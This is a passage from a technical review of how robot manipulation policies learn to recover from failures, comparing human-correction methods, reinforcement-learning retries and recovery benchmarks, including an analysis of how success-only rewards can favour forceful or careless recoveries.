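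On the physical robots, an AI monitor compares recent images with the starting scene every ten seconds. If the task policy is stuck but has disturbed nothing, a person finishes the task. If the scene needs repair and the repair is on a list of trained instructions, the recovery policy gets one attempt of up to 50 seconds. If the repair isn't on the list, or the attempt fails, a person demonstrates it, and that recording is used to train the recovery policy for the next round. Once the monitor classifies the scene as ready, the arm returns to its home position and the task policy restarts.

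The monitor typically takes 4.5 seconds to return a result, and the task policy keeps moving the robot in the meantime. If something falls over just after a check, the robot may continue for about 15 seconds before anything stops it.

Liu and colleagues ran 80 trials at each stage, 20 per task. The initial task policy succeeded in 23.8% of trials. DAgger fine-tuning, which here means further training on the policy's own successes and on people's demonstrations of the task, raised the success rate to 77.5%. Turning on the recovery skills raised it to 87.5%.

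The number of successful trials rose from 19 to 62, and then to 70. Teaching the task better added 43 successes, and the repairs added eight. The fresh attempt that follows each repair may have contributed to some of those eight. People also had to intervene less in the one task for which the team tracked this, taking over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth.

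### What the teacher decides and what the policy has to work out

The teacher in these systems can be a person, a random number generator or a coding agent, and each leaves a different part of the work to the policy.

| | RaC | FLARE | Recova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the recoveries shown? | An operator, responding to the policy's own errors | Random numbers for retries, people for resets | A coding agent in simulation, then operators at the robot |
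| What does the policy decide? | When to back up, how far and how often | When and how to retry, and how to move during a reset | How to move during a named repair |
| What does a separate monitor decide? | There is no monitor | Whether to reset, and which object | Whether to repair, and which repair |
| What restricts a recovery? | The habits the policy has learned | A fixed list of reset skills | A list of repairs, one attempt, 50 seconds |

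None of the three training methods sets a limit on force. RaC's robot has soft grippers and motion software that helps it avoid collisions, but the method's two rules cover where the arm goes and when the episode ends. RaC's operators use ordinary virtual-reality controllers, so they can't feel how hard the robot is pressing. Recova's policies output target positions for the joints, so if something blocks the arm, how hard the arm pushes depends on the motors and their controller rather than on what the teacher intended.

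These experiments account for contact mainly through its visible results. In Recova, drawing a mahjong tile succeeds only if no tile has fallen and the rest of the wall is undisturbed. This criterion would catch a recovery that knocked something over, but not one that scratched a tile. In a supplement to the FLARE paper, Zhao and colleagues write that recoveries must stay within predefined safety constraints and that operators need an emergency override. They propose these as principles for future use, and no step of their training enforces them.

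The systems also differ in how they handle a failure that nobody taught them to recover from. Recova hands the problem to a person if the repair isn't on its list. FLARE can choose only among the resets it has, which Zhao and colleagues concede is a limitation. They also excluded some failures, such as an object that has dropped to the floor. A RaC policy has no list to check, so it outputs some movement in any situation. Its tests varied the positions of familiar objects, so we can infer little from them about how it would handle a kind of failure that no operator had corrected.

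Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this question in *EgoRecovery*, starting a physical robot from staged failures in four tabletop tasks. After training on 50 ordinary demonstrations per task, the robot completed the task in none of 80 trials. Adding 300 recordings of people doing the task correctly by hand made no difference. When the team instead added 50 robot demonstrations of recovery per task, the robot succeeded in 52.5% of trials. Its success rate rose to 85% when they also added 300 recordings per task of people fixing failures by hand, which they could collect ten times as fast as the robot demonstrations. The robot used these recordings only to learn when to make a correction and how large to make it. It learned which direction to move and how to handle contact from the robot demonstrations.

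A learned switch applies this information only when the robot needs to recover. When the switch was always on, success from normal starting positions fell from 80% to 70%, further evidence that recovery training can interfere with attempts that are going well.

The failures in the test were new arrangements of kinds of failure the robot had seen in training. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of recovery still need robot demonstrations. A robot that has learned to lift and realign a misplaced disk may manage the same repair a few centimetres away, but the 85% doesn't measure what it would do if the disk had slid under something else.

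## What does a robot learn from practising on its own failures?

Robots that learn recoveries from demonstrations mostly repeat repairs that somebody chose to record. Reinforcement learning works from the robot's own attempts, so it can strengthen a movement that nobody demonstrated. The kind of recovery the robot learns also depends on the reward, because training keeps whatever raises it and does not limit anything the reward leaves out, such as how hard the fingers press.

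### Retries that nobody demonstrated

Google's *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) was an early large-scale example. It used more than 580,000 grasp attempts by real robots to train a Q-function, a network that estimates how much reward a robot can eventually expect if it makes a given movement in a given situation. The robot revised its grasp as new images came in, and it succeeded in 96% of grasps on objects it had not encountered before.

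Because the estimate concerns the eventual grasp, a movement that grasps nothing can still be worth making. Opening the fingers after a miss, or nudging a block away from its neighbours, earns no immediate reward but can make a later grasp more likely.

In *Dr. Grasp-RL*, Xu, Sun and Zou (2026) measured how much such further attempts contribute. They trained a simulated arm with a five-fingered hand to lift objects. At first the hand started almost around the object, in one of 9,036 computer-generated poses. Later starts had the fingers open, the hand further away and the object somewhere else on the table. The reward grew with the object's height, up to 20 cm, and included a bonus for holding the object at least 18 cm up for more than two seconds. There was no specific reward for retrying or varying the grip, but an ordinary failed grasp didn't end the run, so a robot that tried again could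 still earn reward in the remaining time.

Xu and colleagues tested two policies. The first used information that only a simulator can supply, such as the object's exact mass. The second used only inputs available on a real robot, and learned by imitating the first, including in situations that the second policy's own failures led to. After training on 418 objects, each policy tried to lift 5,031 others, ten times per object, with 20 seconds per run. An attempt began when a finger touched the object and ended once no finger had touched it for 0.3 seconds.

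| | Policy with simulator information | Policy for a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 92.1% | 88.1% |
| Successes on the first attempt | 85.9% | 80.6% |
| On the second | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| On the third | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| On the fourth or later | 3.1% | 4.5% |

Retries produced 14.1% of the first policy's successes and 19.4% of the second's on objects with new shapes, compared with 6.7% and 10.1% on the objects used in training. For each of three earlier grasping policies, retries produced at most 0.8% of successes, but those policies kept their own starting positions and stopping rules, which may have given them fewer chances to retry.

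Xu and colleagues show image sequences, some from a physical robot, in which the hand's wrist angle, fingers or direction of approach changes between a failed contact and the next attempt. They did not count these changes, so the shares in the table include retries that repeated the first grasp.

### Practising from the moment after a miss

A robot that practises whole tasks may spend much of its time on parts it can already do. *FoRe* (Peng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate policy only for retries, starting from the policy that normally approaches and grasps the object. To set up a missed grasp, it moves the arm to a pose from early in the carrying stage and leaves the object where it was. The retry policy then makes several different attempts from that same starting point.

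A retry ends when the robot has switched its grasp on and the force sensor reads above a threshold. The robot then lifts. A steady force reading means that something is hanging from the gripper, and the reward is 1. If the reading drops to almost zero, the reward is 0. Training compares each retry with the others in its group:

> advantage of a retry = its reward − average reward of the group

If two of eight retries succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Training makes all the movements in each success more likely, because its advantage is +0.75, and those in each failure less likely, because its advantage is −0.25. If every retry in a group succeeds, or every retry fails, training on that group changes nothing.

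During a task, a controller calls the retry policy when the grasp command is on but the force reading has fallen to or below the threshold. When Peng and colleagues let low force alone trigger a retry, the controller also retried after the robot had put an object down on purpose, and success on their simulated tasks fell from 87.6% to 80.1%. The method also needs the gripper to reach the object, because without contact the controller never moves past the approach.

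The practice covers only misses that leave the object where it was, so the policy never practises with a mug that the first attempt knocked over.

Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, leave the failed scene as it is and change the policy between one attempt and the next. The arm returns to its starting pose, but the objects stay where the failure left them. Before the next attempt, the software does the following:

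1. It reviews the failed attempt with a value function, a network that estimates how well the task is going. It picks out the 10% of action chunks with the worst change in that estimate.
2. For each of these chunks, it draws 64 alternatives from the policy. It drops those too close to the failed movement or too far from it, and keeps the eight with the highest estimated value.
3. It makes ten small training updates, which take about 1.5 to 3 seconds, so that the policy favours the alternatives over the failed movement.
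4. During the retry, it adds small random shifts to some of the movements, in case the policy's own range of movements contains nothing that works.

In one simulated run, the gripper pushed a can away while trying to grasp it. The software traced the failure to the moment of contact, and the robot grasped the can on its second attempt.

The alternatives in the second step were essential. When Hao and colleagues trained the policy only to avoid its failed movements, average success across five tasks was 61.3%, compared with 68.3% for retrying with the unchanged policy and 74.9% for the full method. Apparently, a policy that learns only what to avoid can lose movements that the tasks still require.

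Sending the robot back as soon as the estimate fell, instead of waiting for the attempt to end, lowered the average to 56.2% because the robot kept returning to earlier positions and made too little progress. Some movements that look like the start of a failure lead to success if the robot carries on.

Hao and colleagues select alternatives using only their distance from the failed movement and their estimated value. They describe the favoured alternatives as safer, but the selection doesn't check what the arm might hit. Because rapid random movements can damage a real robot, they smooth the shifts on the physical arm and apply them only to the hand's position, not its rotation. They name safer exploration as future work.

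Changing the policy on the job also affects how far earlier test results apply, because after a failure the robot runs a slightly different policy from the one tested.

### Better attempts, or only more of them?

Extra attempts raise the success rate even if the robot learns nothing in between. Both teams ran a comparison that separates the two effects.

| Average success in simulation | Without added retries | Retries, no training on failures | Retries after training on failures |
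|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, six tasks | 47.0% | 59.1% | 63.4% |
| Hao and colleagues, three other tasks | 52.2% | 64.9% | 70.9% |
| Peng and colleagues, 22 tasks with a suction gripper | 76.2% | 82.4% | 87.6% |

In the first two rows, the robot had up to five attempts per run, and the extra attempts account for about 12 points in each. Training on failures added four to six points in all three rows. The starting figure in the third row already includes a seven-point gain from replacing the original VLA with separate policies for grasping and carrying.

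The results on physical robots can't be broken down this way. Peng and colleagues used an arm with a vacuum gripper and trained the retry policy on the robot itself. Average success rose from 48.3% to 70.0% when the underlying model was π0.5, and from 26.7% to 51.7% with a smaller model called VLA-Adapter. Hao and colleagues had an arm close a drawer, put a lid on a pot and pour tea, with 20 runs per task and up to three attempts per run. The success rate was 11.7 percentage points higher than with a single attempt, or seven more successes in 60 runs. Some of those seven would probably have come from simply trying again.

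Easy tasks may also leave little room for improvement. On the standard LIBERO tasks, Peng and colleagues' method raised π0.5's success rate from 92.1% to 98.3%. CycleVLA, another system, which goes back to an earlier step and tries again, reached 97.9%.

### A rough push that works

Suppose the robot with the coffee mug practises with the reward that Peng and colleagues use. After missing the handle, it retries four times from the same position. In one retry, the gripper shoves the mug against the wall, closes hard and lifts it. In the other three, it reaches gently for the handle and the mug slips out.

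The shove gets a reward of 1 and the three gentle reaches get 0, so the average is 0.25. Training makes the above-average shove more likely and the below-average reaches less likely. The reward doesn't include damage such as a chipped rim or coffee on the wall. The force sensor doesn't help either, because the reward depends on whether the reading shows a load, and a crushing grip shows one just as a light grip does.

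An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for excessive force. The table shows the advantages for the same four retries under two penalty sizes.

| Reward | Shove that lifts the mug | Each gentle reach that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Success, minus 0.5 for excessive force | +0.375 | −0.125 |
| Success, minus 1.5 for excessive force | −0.375 | +0.125 |

The smaller penalty halves the effect, but the shove still scores higher. The larger penalty makes the shove score lower, but training then favours reaches that don't lift anything, and a robot that never touched the mug would score just as well.

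The smaller penalty becomes useful once a gentle retry succeeds. If one of the three gentle reaches lifts the mug, that reach has an advantage of +0.625, while the shove has only +0.125. The penalty can therefore steer a policy towards gentle recovery, but only if the robot sometimes finds one that works. Without any penalty, both successes would have an advantage of +0.5, and over many groups the policy would become more likely to use whichever movement worked more often.

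### Labelling the good and bad parts of a run

One score for a whole attempt says little about a task that takes minutes, because a successful run can contain mistakes and a failed run can contain useful work. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π∗0.6*, describe RECAP, a method developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence for tasks that last 5 to 15 minutes. The training data combines demonstrations, the robot's own runs and stretches in which an expert took over. A person labels each run as a success or a failure, and that label determines the reward:

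> each step before the end: −1
>
> end of a successful run: 0
>
> end of a failed run: a large penalty

A value function learns to predict the total from any point in the run. In a run that will succeed, that total is minus the number of steps left. Software compares the robot's progress after each action chunk with the prediction. If the result exceeds a threshold set for the task, the chunk gets the label "Advantage: positive". Otherwise it gets a negative label. The policy trains on both kinds of chunk, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is at work, the input always contains the positive label.

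A value function lets the policy learn a repair without also learning to make the mistake. In one laundry run, the robot folds a shirt, crumples it when its left arm swings up, and then folds it again. The run counts as a success, but the value function assigns a negative advantage to the crumpling. RaC's operators get a similar result by leaving the mistake out of the data.

An expert's corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always choose the best movement and that taking over mid-run can disrupt it. A rough correction would therefore still be labelled positive.

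The penalty for each step also affects which recovery the robot learns. Suppose dragging the mug past the vase takes 20 steps, while setting it down and taking a better grip takes 50. Both put the mug on the shelf, but the drag totals −20 and the regrasp −50, so training favours the drag. A reward for success alone would score them equally. Knocking over the vase would lower the score only if it delayed the robot or if the person labelling the run marked it as a failure.

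Practice under this reward made the robots faster and more reliable. Compared with the same model before it practised on the target task, RECAP more than doubled successful runs per hour and roughly halved failures, both for making espresso and for folding a varied mix of laundry. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the mixed laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours. Better recoveries, fewer mistakes and quicker movements would all raise the number of successful runs per hour, and the figures don't separate their effects.

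Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, use labels between 0 and 1. Every moment of a successful run gets 1, and so does the repair in a run that recovered. The part of that run that led into the mistake gets 0. A run that failed for good starts with an estimate of how far it got, which comes from comparing its video with videos of successes, and the label then fades:

> label = estimated progress × (1 − fraction of the run elapsed)³

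If the estimate is 0.6, the label is 0.6 at the start of the run, 0.075 halfway through and less than 0.001 nine-tenths of the way through. The early reach was probably sound even though the run ended badly, so the policy can still learn from it. As in RECAP, the policy takes the label as an input, and during deployment it always receives the highest value.

The robot's own runs supply some of the failures in this data but none of the repairs. In simulation, a planning program with full knowledge of the scene produces the repairs. For the physical robots, a person steers the arms into a failure and then out of it. The labels can still teach a policy which recorded movements to favour.

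To test recovery separately from ordinary skill, the team built FRBench, a benchmark that forces a mistake in each run and measures whether the robot still completes the task. Its simulated dataset has 23,453 runs across 46 tasks, including 6,392 recoveries. The forced mistakes are closing the gripper too early, dropping the object, and aiming the hand at the wrong place or at the wrong angle. In the main simulated test, the gripper stays open for about a second as the robot tries to grasp. Over ten tasks, π0.5 succeeded in about 15% of these runs, while Liufu and colleagues' policy succeeded in 37% with standard scenes and 43% with randomised ones.

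The headline result, a rise in success rate from 20% to 75% when a person disturbs the physical robot, needs careful interpretation. It covers two tasks with ten trials each, or 15 successes instead of four, and it required four times the original amount of recovery data. With the original amount, the full method averaged 30% over four tasks, while a simpler version averaged 37.5%. The simpler version learned from demonstrations and from repairs separated from the mistakes that preceded them, without any value labels.

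The labels helped once there was enough data. In disturbed towel-folding trials, a policy trained on the larger dataset without labels succeeded twice in ten trials, and one trained with labels succeeded seven times. In a separate towel test, the same policy succeeded in 22 of 30 trials when its input contained the highest label and in 14 of 30 when it contained the lowest. Liufu and colleagues also compared their method with another group's reproduction of RECAP's labelling step, using twice the original amount of recovery data. Their method succeeded in 65% of disturbed trials and the reproduction in 60%, a difference of one trial in 20.

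### What the scores include

Few of these scores depend directly on how a robot handles objects. The table lists the reward or label that each method uses in training. For Hao and colleagues, it lists the version used on physical robots, because their simulated tasks use the simulator's built-in rewards.

| | What earns a high score | Time | Contact force | Other objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
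| Peng and colleagues (FoRe) | Object passes the lift test | Not counted | Shows whether the robot holds something; pressing harder costs nothing | Not counted |
| Hao and colleagues (FAR) | 3 for completing the task | −0.1 per step | Not counted | Only if they delay or prevent success |
| Amin and colleagues (RECAP) | A run labelled as a success | −1 per step | Not counted | Only if they delay success or change the label |
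| Liufu and colleagues (RePO-VLA) | Success, or a repair that restores progress | Labels in failed runs fade; speed earns nothing | Not counted | No separate term |
| Xu and colleagues (Dr. Grasp-RL) | Lifting the object and holding it up | Earlier success earns more | Not counted | Not counted |

The preference for speed in the last row comes from the success bonus, which is larger when more time is left in the run. Success after 5 seconds brings a bonus of about 77, compared with about 63 after 10 seconds.

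Changing the score can change the outcome a great deal. *ReCoVLA* (2026) leaves a VLA untouched and trains a second policy in simulation to correct it after a failure. The corrections affect only the robot's base and torso. A separate vision-language model identifies the type of failure and the stage of recovery, then selects which parts of a reward should apply. The paper's project page compares several rewards on a physical robot, in three tasks with 20 trials each:

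| Reward used to train the corrections | Average success |
|---|---|
| No corrections | 27% |
| Reward for the task as a whole | 27% |
| All failure-related rewards, weighted equally | 40% |
| Rewards selected for the failure and stage | 62% |

Practising with the task reward brought no average gain, and in sorting vegetables it lowered success from 25% to 10%. The same setup could in principle also penalise force or disturbed objects. But these comparisons measure only task performance, so they can't show whether the more successful corrections were also gentler.

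Developers can also set a stricter standard for success. In one experiment, Amin and colleagues counted a T-shirt as folded only if the collar was centred and facing up. They laid the shirt down in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 practice runs each, with no human corrections, the robot succeeded in 97% of trials. A developer could use the same approach to discourage damage, by marking every run that spills coffee or scrapes the wall as a failure.

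Physical Intelligence's criteria for assembling boxes already include damage to the box. Amin and colleagues say they base their reported success rates on these criteria, but don't explicitly say that the same judgement sets the training reward. If it does, a robot that crushes a box receives the same penalty as one that never finishes it. The person labelling the run still has to notice the damage, and a light dent receives the same penalty as a flattened box.

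Other research has made safety part of the training goal. Hao and colleagues cite studies, including *Recovery RL* (2021), that use reinforcement learning to bring robots back from unsafe states. In this training, recovery means getting away from danger, which isn't always the same as finishing the task.

Training with a force penalty also doesn't guarantee that the robot can sense force afterwards. In simulation, Xu and colleagues' first policy receives contact forces and 600 touch readings, so it could learn from a penalty to respond to pressure. The policy that runs on the physical hand receives neither. It could learn to handle objects more gently by imitating the first policy, but it could detect excessive pressure during a grasp only indirectly, for example when the fingers stop short of their commanded positions.

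## How reliably do current robot policies recover?

A robot with a high success rate may be good at recovering, or it may make few mistakes. In 2026 several groups built tests that distinguish these cases by starting a policy after something has gone wrong. Most of these tests run in simulation, where researchers can restore the same failed scene for every policy.

### Four levels of difficulty

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO-Recover by running six policies undisturbed on 130 simulated tasks and collecting the failed runs. A vision-language model found the moment of failure in each video and proposed a difficulty level, which experienced robot operators then checked. In the test, the simulator restores the failed scene, and a policy has up to 520 control steps, or 26 seconds, to complete the original task.

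Each policy gets ten attempts at each of the 2,178 scenarios. The simulator shifts loose objects by up to 2 cm each time. The gripper starts open in five attempts and fully closed in the other five. The closed start is a hard test because even the winning robot in the BEHAVIOR Challenge often got stuck with its gripper closed and empty.

The table applies the four levels to the coffee mug from earlier. Testing six policies on four groups of tasks, called suites, gives 24 success rates per level.

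| Level | What the robot has to do | Example | Range of success rates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the action | The gripper missed and the mug hasn't moved | 7.4–56.9% | 33% |
| 2 | Adapt the action | The mug has turned, so the handle faces another way | 3.6–41.9% | 22% |
| 3 | Restore the object | The mug is on its side and has to stand upright first | 4.2–35.2% | 14% |
| 4 | Restore the surroundings | The vase now blocks the shelf and has to move first | 0–12.4% | 3% |

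On LIBERO-100, the longest and most varied suite, no policy recovered from any level-4 failure. Two of these policies, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5, succeed in 97.1% and 86.5% of runs on the ordinary LIBERO tasks.

The decline is clear on average but not in every row of the results. On the spatial-relations suite, Wan2-Policy recovered from 3.6% of level-2 failures but 12.4% of level-4 failures. Level-4 failures are the rarest, so their recovery rates are based on fewer scenarios. The published results for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT are identical at all four levels on LIBERO-100 and at several levels elsewhere, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The ranking of individual policies is therefore less reliable than the overall decline.

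Liu and colleagues also divided the failed runs into the period before the failure, the failure itself and its aftermath, which begins once the scene has settled. They compared average success across the periods:

| Suite | Before the failure | In the aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 15.0% | 6.7% |
| LIBERO-Object | 38.3% | 5.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 35.5% | 4.0% |
| LIBERO-100 | 26.2% | 0.3% |

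Success rates before the failure were already low, presumably because these runs were about to go wrong. They also fell between the failure and its aftermath. Liu and colleagues suggest that repeated unsuccessful attempts push the scene into less and less familiar states. In one bowl-stacking run, they saved the simulation every 20 steps and restarted the policy from each saved point. The policy completed the task from the two points before the failure but from none of the later ones.

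### What improves recovery

On all four suites, policies recovered less often as the number of actions between observations rose from 4 to 32, or from 0.2 to 1.6 seconds. The Toronto student's robot, however, did better with 50 actions between observations than when it replanned at every step. Both results could hold if a few actions between observations work better than either one or many.

Adding an image of the scene at the start of the task also raised recovery rates, from 20.8% to 26.8% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 17.8% to 18.9% for GR00T N1.5. This may be because the policy could compare the image with the current scene and identify what had moved. However, an appendix to the paper describes the extra input as the eight frames before the current one, which would give the policy a short memory rather than a picture of how the scene should look.

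The third experiment added 3,184 human demonstrations of recovery to the training data, where they made up about 40% of the frames.

| | Recovery test, before → after | Ordinary tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20.8% → 25.4% | 97.1% → 96.6% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 17.8% → 21.2% | 86.5% → 87.2% |

(OpenVLA-OFT's four suite results before the extra training average 23.0%, not the stated 20.8%, so its gains from the image and the demonstrations may be about two points smaller.)

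Liu and colleagues conclude that the policies learned how to act from a failed state but not how to detect a failure during their own run. The recovery test places the robot in the failed state, whereas in an ordinary run the policy has to respond to the failure as it happens.

That may be right, but these numbers can't establish it, because ordinary runs contain too few failures. OpenVLA-OFT fails in 2.9% of them. Even if its recovery rate in ordinary runs rose by the full 4.6 points, the training would rescue fewer than two runs in a thousand. The same calculation for GR00T N1.5 gives about five in a thousand, and its score rose by seven in a thousand. Ordinary success should therefore change very little whether or not the skill carried over.

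### Does the robot notice that it has failed?

*CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that noticing a failure matters. Its benchmark, FSR-Bench, has 36 failure scenarios for simulated two-armed robots. In the 21 easy ones, such as a missed grasp, a single correction is usually enough. The 15 hard ones, which include tipped or dropped objects and an occupied target, take several steps or both arms.

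Xiao and colleagues gave each policy 50 demonstrations of every type of recovery, then tested it with and without a separate monitor. The monitor estimates the 3D positions of the gripper, object and target from camera images. If they are misaligned, it sends the policy a command to adjust or repeat the current step.

| Recovery rate | Easy, alone | Easy, with monitor | Hard, alone | Hard, with monitor |
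|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 38.8% | 57.2% | 15.8% | 21.2% |
| π0-FAST | 24.4% | 32.6% | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| RDT-1B | 21.8% | 25.2% | 2.6% | 6.0% |

Since the training data was the same, the gains come from the monitor. But the monitor also selects the correction, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from detecting failures and how much from choosing corrections. For most hard failures, none of the three policies recovered, with or without the monitor.

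Extra time alone does little to improve a policy's success rate. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, doubling the time limit on LIBERO's longest tasks raised the success rates of three policies by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points. With the same doubled limit, adding a failure predictor and retracing the arm's recent path cut their failure rates by 19% to 48%.

A failure predictor can also interrupt a run that was going well. The paper gives the trade-off as a formula:

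> change in success rate = share of failures rescued × failure rate − share of successes spoiled × success rate

A failure predictor has to be more accurate the better the policy already is. On one LIBERO suite, π0.5 succeeds 124 times for every failure. If false alarms spoiled 1% of those successes, the policy would succeed less often overall, even if every failure were rescued.

Some tests avoid this problem by telling the recovery system when to start. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) describes a method that steers the robot towards an image of a later stage of the task, which the policy generated before starting the task. The method raised success on LIBERO tasks with injected failures from 56.3% to 74.0%. The experimenters aligned the start of each recovery with the injected failure, but a robot in real use would have to decide when to start recovering.

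### Many repetitions, few recoveries

Yu and Qiu measured recovery in their 320 trials on the SO-101, a physical robot arm with loose joints and imprecise motors. They ran each of the four policies 20 times on each task: moving a pen, sorting coloured blocks, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. Three of the policies are VLAs. The fourth, ACT, learns by imitation without earlier training on images and language.

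Yu and Qiu counted a recovery when the robot got back to a valid state after a mistake and carried on with the task, without human help.

| Policy | Trials that succeeded | Recoveries | Failed trials with a repetition loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56.25% | 8 of 26 (30.77%) | 91% |
| Wall-X | 51.25% | 8 of 39 (20.51%) | 100% |
| ACT | 33.75% | 2 of 31 (6.45%) | 92% |
| SmolVLA | 32.5% | 1 of 31 (3.23%) | 94% |

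The percentages are rough estimates. With 8 recoveries in 26 opportunities, π0.5's true rate could plausibly be between about 17% and 50%. Wall-X's could be between about 11% and 36%, so the study doesn't establish which of the two recovers better. It gives stronger evidence of a difference between π0.5 and SmolVLA.

Packing snacks accounted for 11 of the 19 recoveries, perhaps because a robot that drops a snack can simply pick it up again. In sorting blocks, the four policies together recovered once in 39 opportunities.

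The number of recovery opportunities also depends on what the observers counted. ACT failed all 20 of its sorting trials, but the study lists only seven recovery opportunities in those trials. If the uncounted failures had been included as opportunities, ACT's recovery rate would have been even lower.

Repetition loops, in which the robot keeps moving without getting closer to the goal, occurred in 171 of the 181 failed trials. After a mistake, these robots usually kept moving, often by trying much the same thing again, which rarely worked. A high number of retries is therefore not evidence that a robot can recover.

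### A robot's own mistakes

A robot at work has to recover from its own mistakes, but many tests mix failures from several policies. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of failure. They used 2,000 scenarios, half from LIBERO and half from RoboTwin, a collection of simulated tasks for two arms. In each scenario, the simulator replays the recorded actions of an earlier run up to the point where that run went wrong, and then the policy under test takes over. The researchers kept 200 scenarios from each collection for testing and the rest for training.

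Each scenario has two labels. The first is the stage the robot has to resume: approaching an object, making contact, moving it or placing it. The second is what went wrong: the robot went for the wrong target, is in the wrong pose or has lost progress, or the scene has changed.

How often a policy recovers from the same kind of error can depend on the stage of the task. LingBot-VA, the best policy on RoboTwin overall, recovered from a wrong pose 86% of the time while approaching an object and 22% while placing one. During an approach the robot can usually aim again, but during placement it has to correct the position of something it is already holding.

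Success rates on ordinary runs were a poor guide to recovery rates. On LIBERO, UnifoLM had the highest success rate on ordinary runs, 98.83%, but recovered in only 48.00% of attempts. π0.5 succeeded in 94.17% of ordinary runs and had the highest recovery rate, 64.40%. On RoboTwin, π0.5 succeeded in 34.50% of ordinary runs and 32.60% of recovery attempts, so it did almost as well from a failed scene as from a fresh one.

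The failures in the RoboTwin test came from four of the six policies tested. Each of the four recovered from only 15% to 20% of its own failures, while the best of the other policies recovered from 58% to 70% of the same failures, so most of them could be recovered from. A likely explanation for the gap is that a policy trying again still has the weakness that caused its mistake, such as a tendency to misjudge a certain object's position.

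The selection of scenarios lowers those rates. Annotators discarded any mistake that the original run went on to correct, so a policy tested on its own failures faces only those it has already failed to fix once. Its recovery rate across all its mistakes, including small ones it corrects at once, would be higher than 15% to 20%.

As a second filter, Li and colleagues had four policies try each candidate scenario five times and kept the scenario only if between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded. The recovery rates therefore exclude failures that the four policies almost always or almost never repaired. The remaining scenarios were challenging even for a person, who completed 82% of a sample of 50 LIBERO scenarios by remote control.

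The team also tried to improve π0.5's recovery on LIBERO. Starting it 30 steps before the point of failure raised its recovery rate from 64.4% to 74.0%. Letting it continue from the failure until a trained monitor triggered an alarm, then going back 30 steps, raised the rate to 77.0%. Going back in a simulator can restore the objects as well as the arm, so the gain may be smaller on a physical robot.

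### One policy, five recovery rates

Tests that define failure differently give very different results even for policies with the same name. The table lists five rates for π0.5.

| Test | How the failure arose | What counts as recovery | π0.5's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboRecover, LIBERO tasks | Mostly from random shifts added to a policy's movements | Completing the task | 64.4% |
| RoboRecover, RoboTwin tasks | In failed runs of four policies | Completing the task | 32.6% |
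| SO-101 arm | In π0.5's own runs on the physical robot | Returning to a valid state and carrying on | 30.8% |
| RoboRecover, RoboTwin tasks, own failures | In π0.5's own failed runs | Completing the task | 15.2% |
| FRBench, simulated | Experimenters held the gripper open for about a second | Completing the task | 15.0–15.4% |

FRBench and the SO-101 study used different tasks, and each team trained its copy of π0.5 on different data. The policy's recovery rate is twice as high on the SO-101, a cheap physical arm, but these differences mean the two rates aren't directly comparable. The SO-101 study also has a more lenient criterion, because it counts a return to a valid state as a recovery even if the robot later fails the task. FSR-Bench likewise counts reaching a set recovery target, which may come before the end of the task.

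An injected failure may not impede every task. Liufu and colleagues found that holding the gripper open cut π0.5's average success in FRBench's standard scenes from 27.4% to 15.0%. But two of the ten tasks, opening a laptop and pressing a stapler, may not need a grasp. π0.5 opened the laptop in 64% of the disturbed runs and 52% of the undisturbed ones, and pressed the stapler in 58% and 60%, respectively. On the other eight tasks, its average success fell from about 20% to 3.5%.

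A tested policy can differ from the released policy of the same name. Liu and colleagues trained all their policies in one common framework, and their π0 uses Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model newer than the original π0. Their π0 score therefore doesn't measure the version its developer released.

The tests also leave out some policies. LIBERO-Recover includes failures that π0.5 produced but doesn't test π0.5 itself, and FSR-Bench doesn't test it either. None of these tests covers Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6, Generalist's GEN-1.5 or Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5. Li and colleagues favoured policies that anyone can download, which makes their results easier to check but excludes many of the companies' newest systems.

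### A general-purpose model at the controls

The most recent results are from *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different kind of policy. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, controlled robots directly in 12 sets of manipulation tasks. It wrote numerical movement commands as text, without training for the specific task. Unlike many current VLAs, it also received the history of the run so far.

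The model had to write down the intended result of each action. An action counted as a failure if it didn't produce that result, and the failure counted as recovered if a later action fixed the problem. GPT-6 Astra recovered from 38.9% of its failures within ten actions and from 57.7% by the end of the run. At least one action failed in 49.8% of its successful runs.

Runs with one or two failed actions still succeeded less often than runs with none (40.3% versus 75.1%). Part of that gap probably arises because harder tasks produce more mistakes.

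Recovery also depended on the kind of mistake. The model corrected most missed grasps, unfinished movements and collisions. It corrected only about a third of alignment errors, such as a plug slightly off its socket, and about a third of cases where it reached the right place but the contact didn't have the intended effect. Extra actions didn't eliminate this difference.

GPT-6 Astra also judged which actions had failed. Its judgements matched human labels of the outcome for 79% of 400 actions. Agreement rose above 90% after the annotators reviewed the disputed cases alongside the model's reasoning, a procedure that may have favoured the model.

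The 57.7% isn't directly comparable with π0.5's rates because Du and colleagues counted every action that missed its stated aim, including slips that one more movement could fix, while RoboRecover and LIBERO-Recover select mistakes that had derailed a run. Even with the history of the run, GPT-6 Astra still sometimes failed to detect its mistakes. In 9.5% of its grasp failures, it continued the lifting or carrying motion with an empty gripper after losing the object.

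## How can a recovery cause harm that the approved plan did not include?

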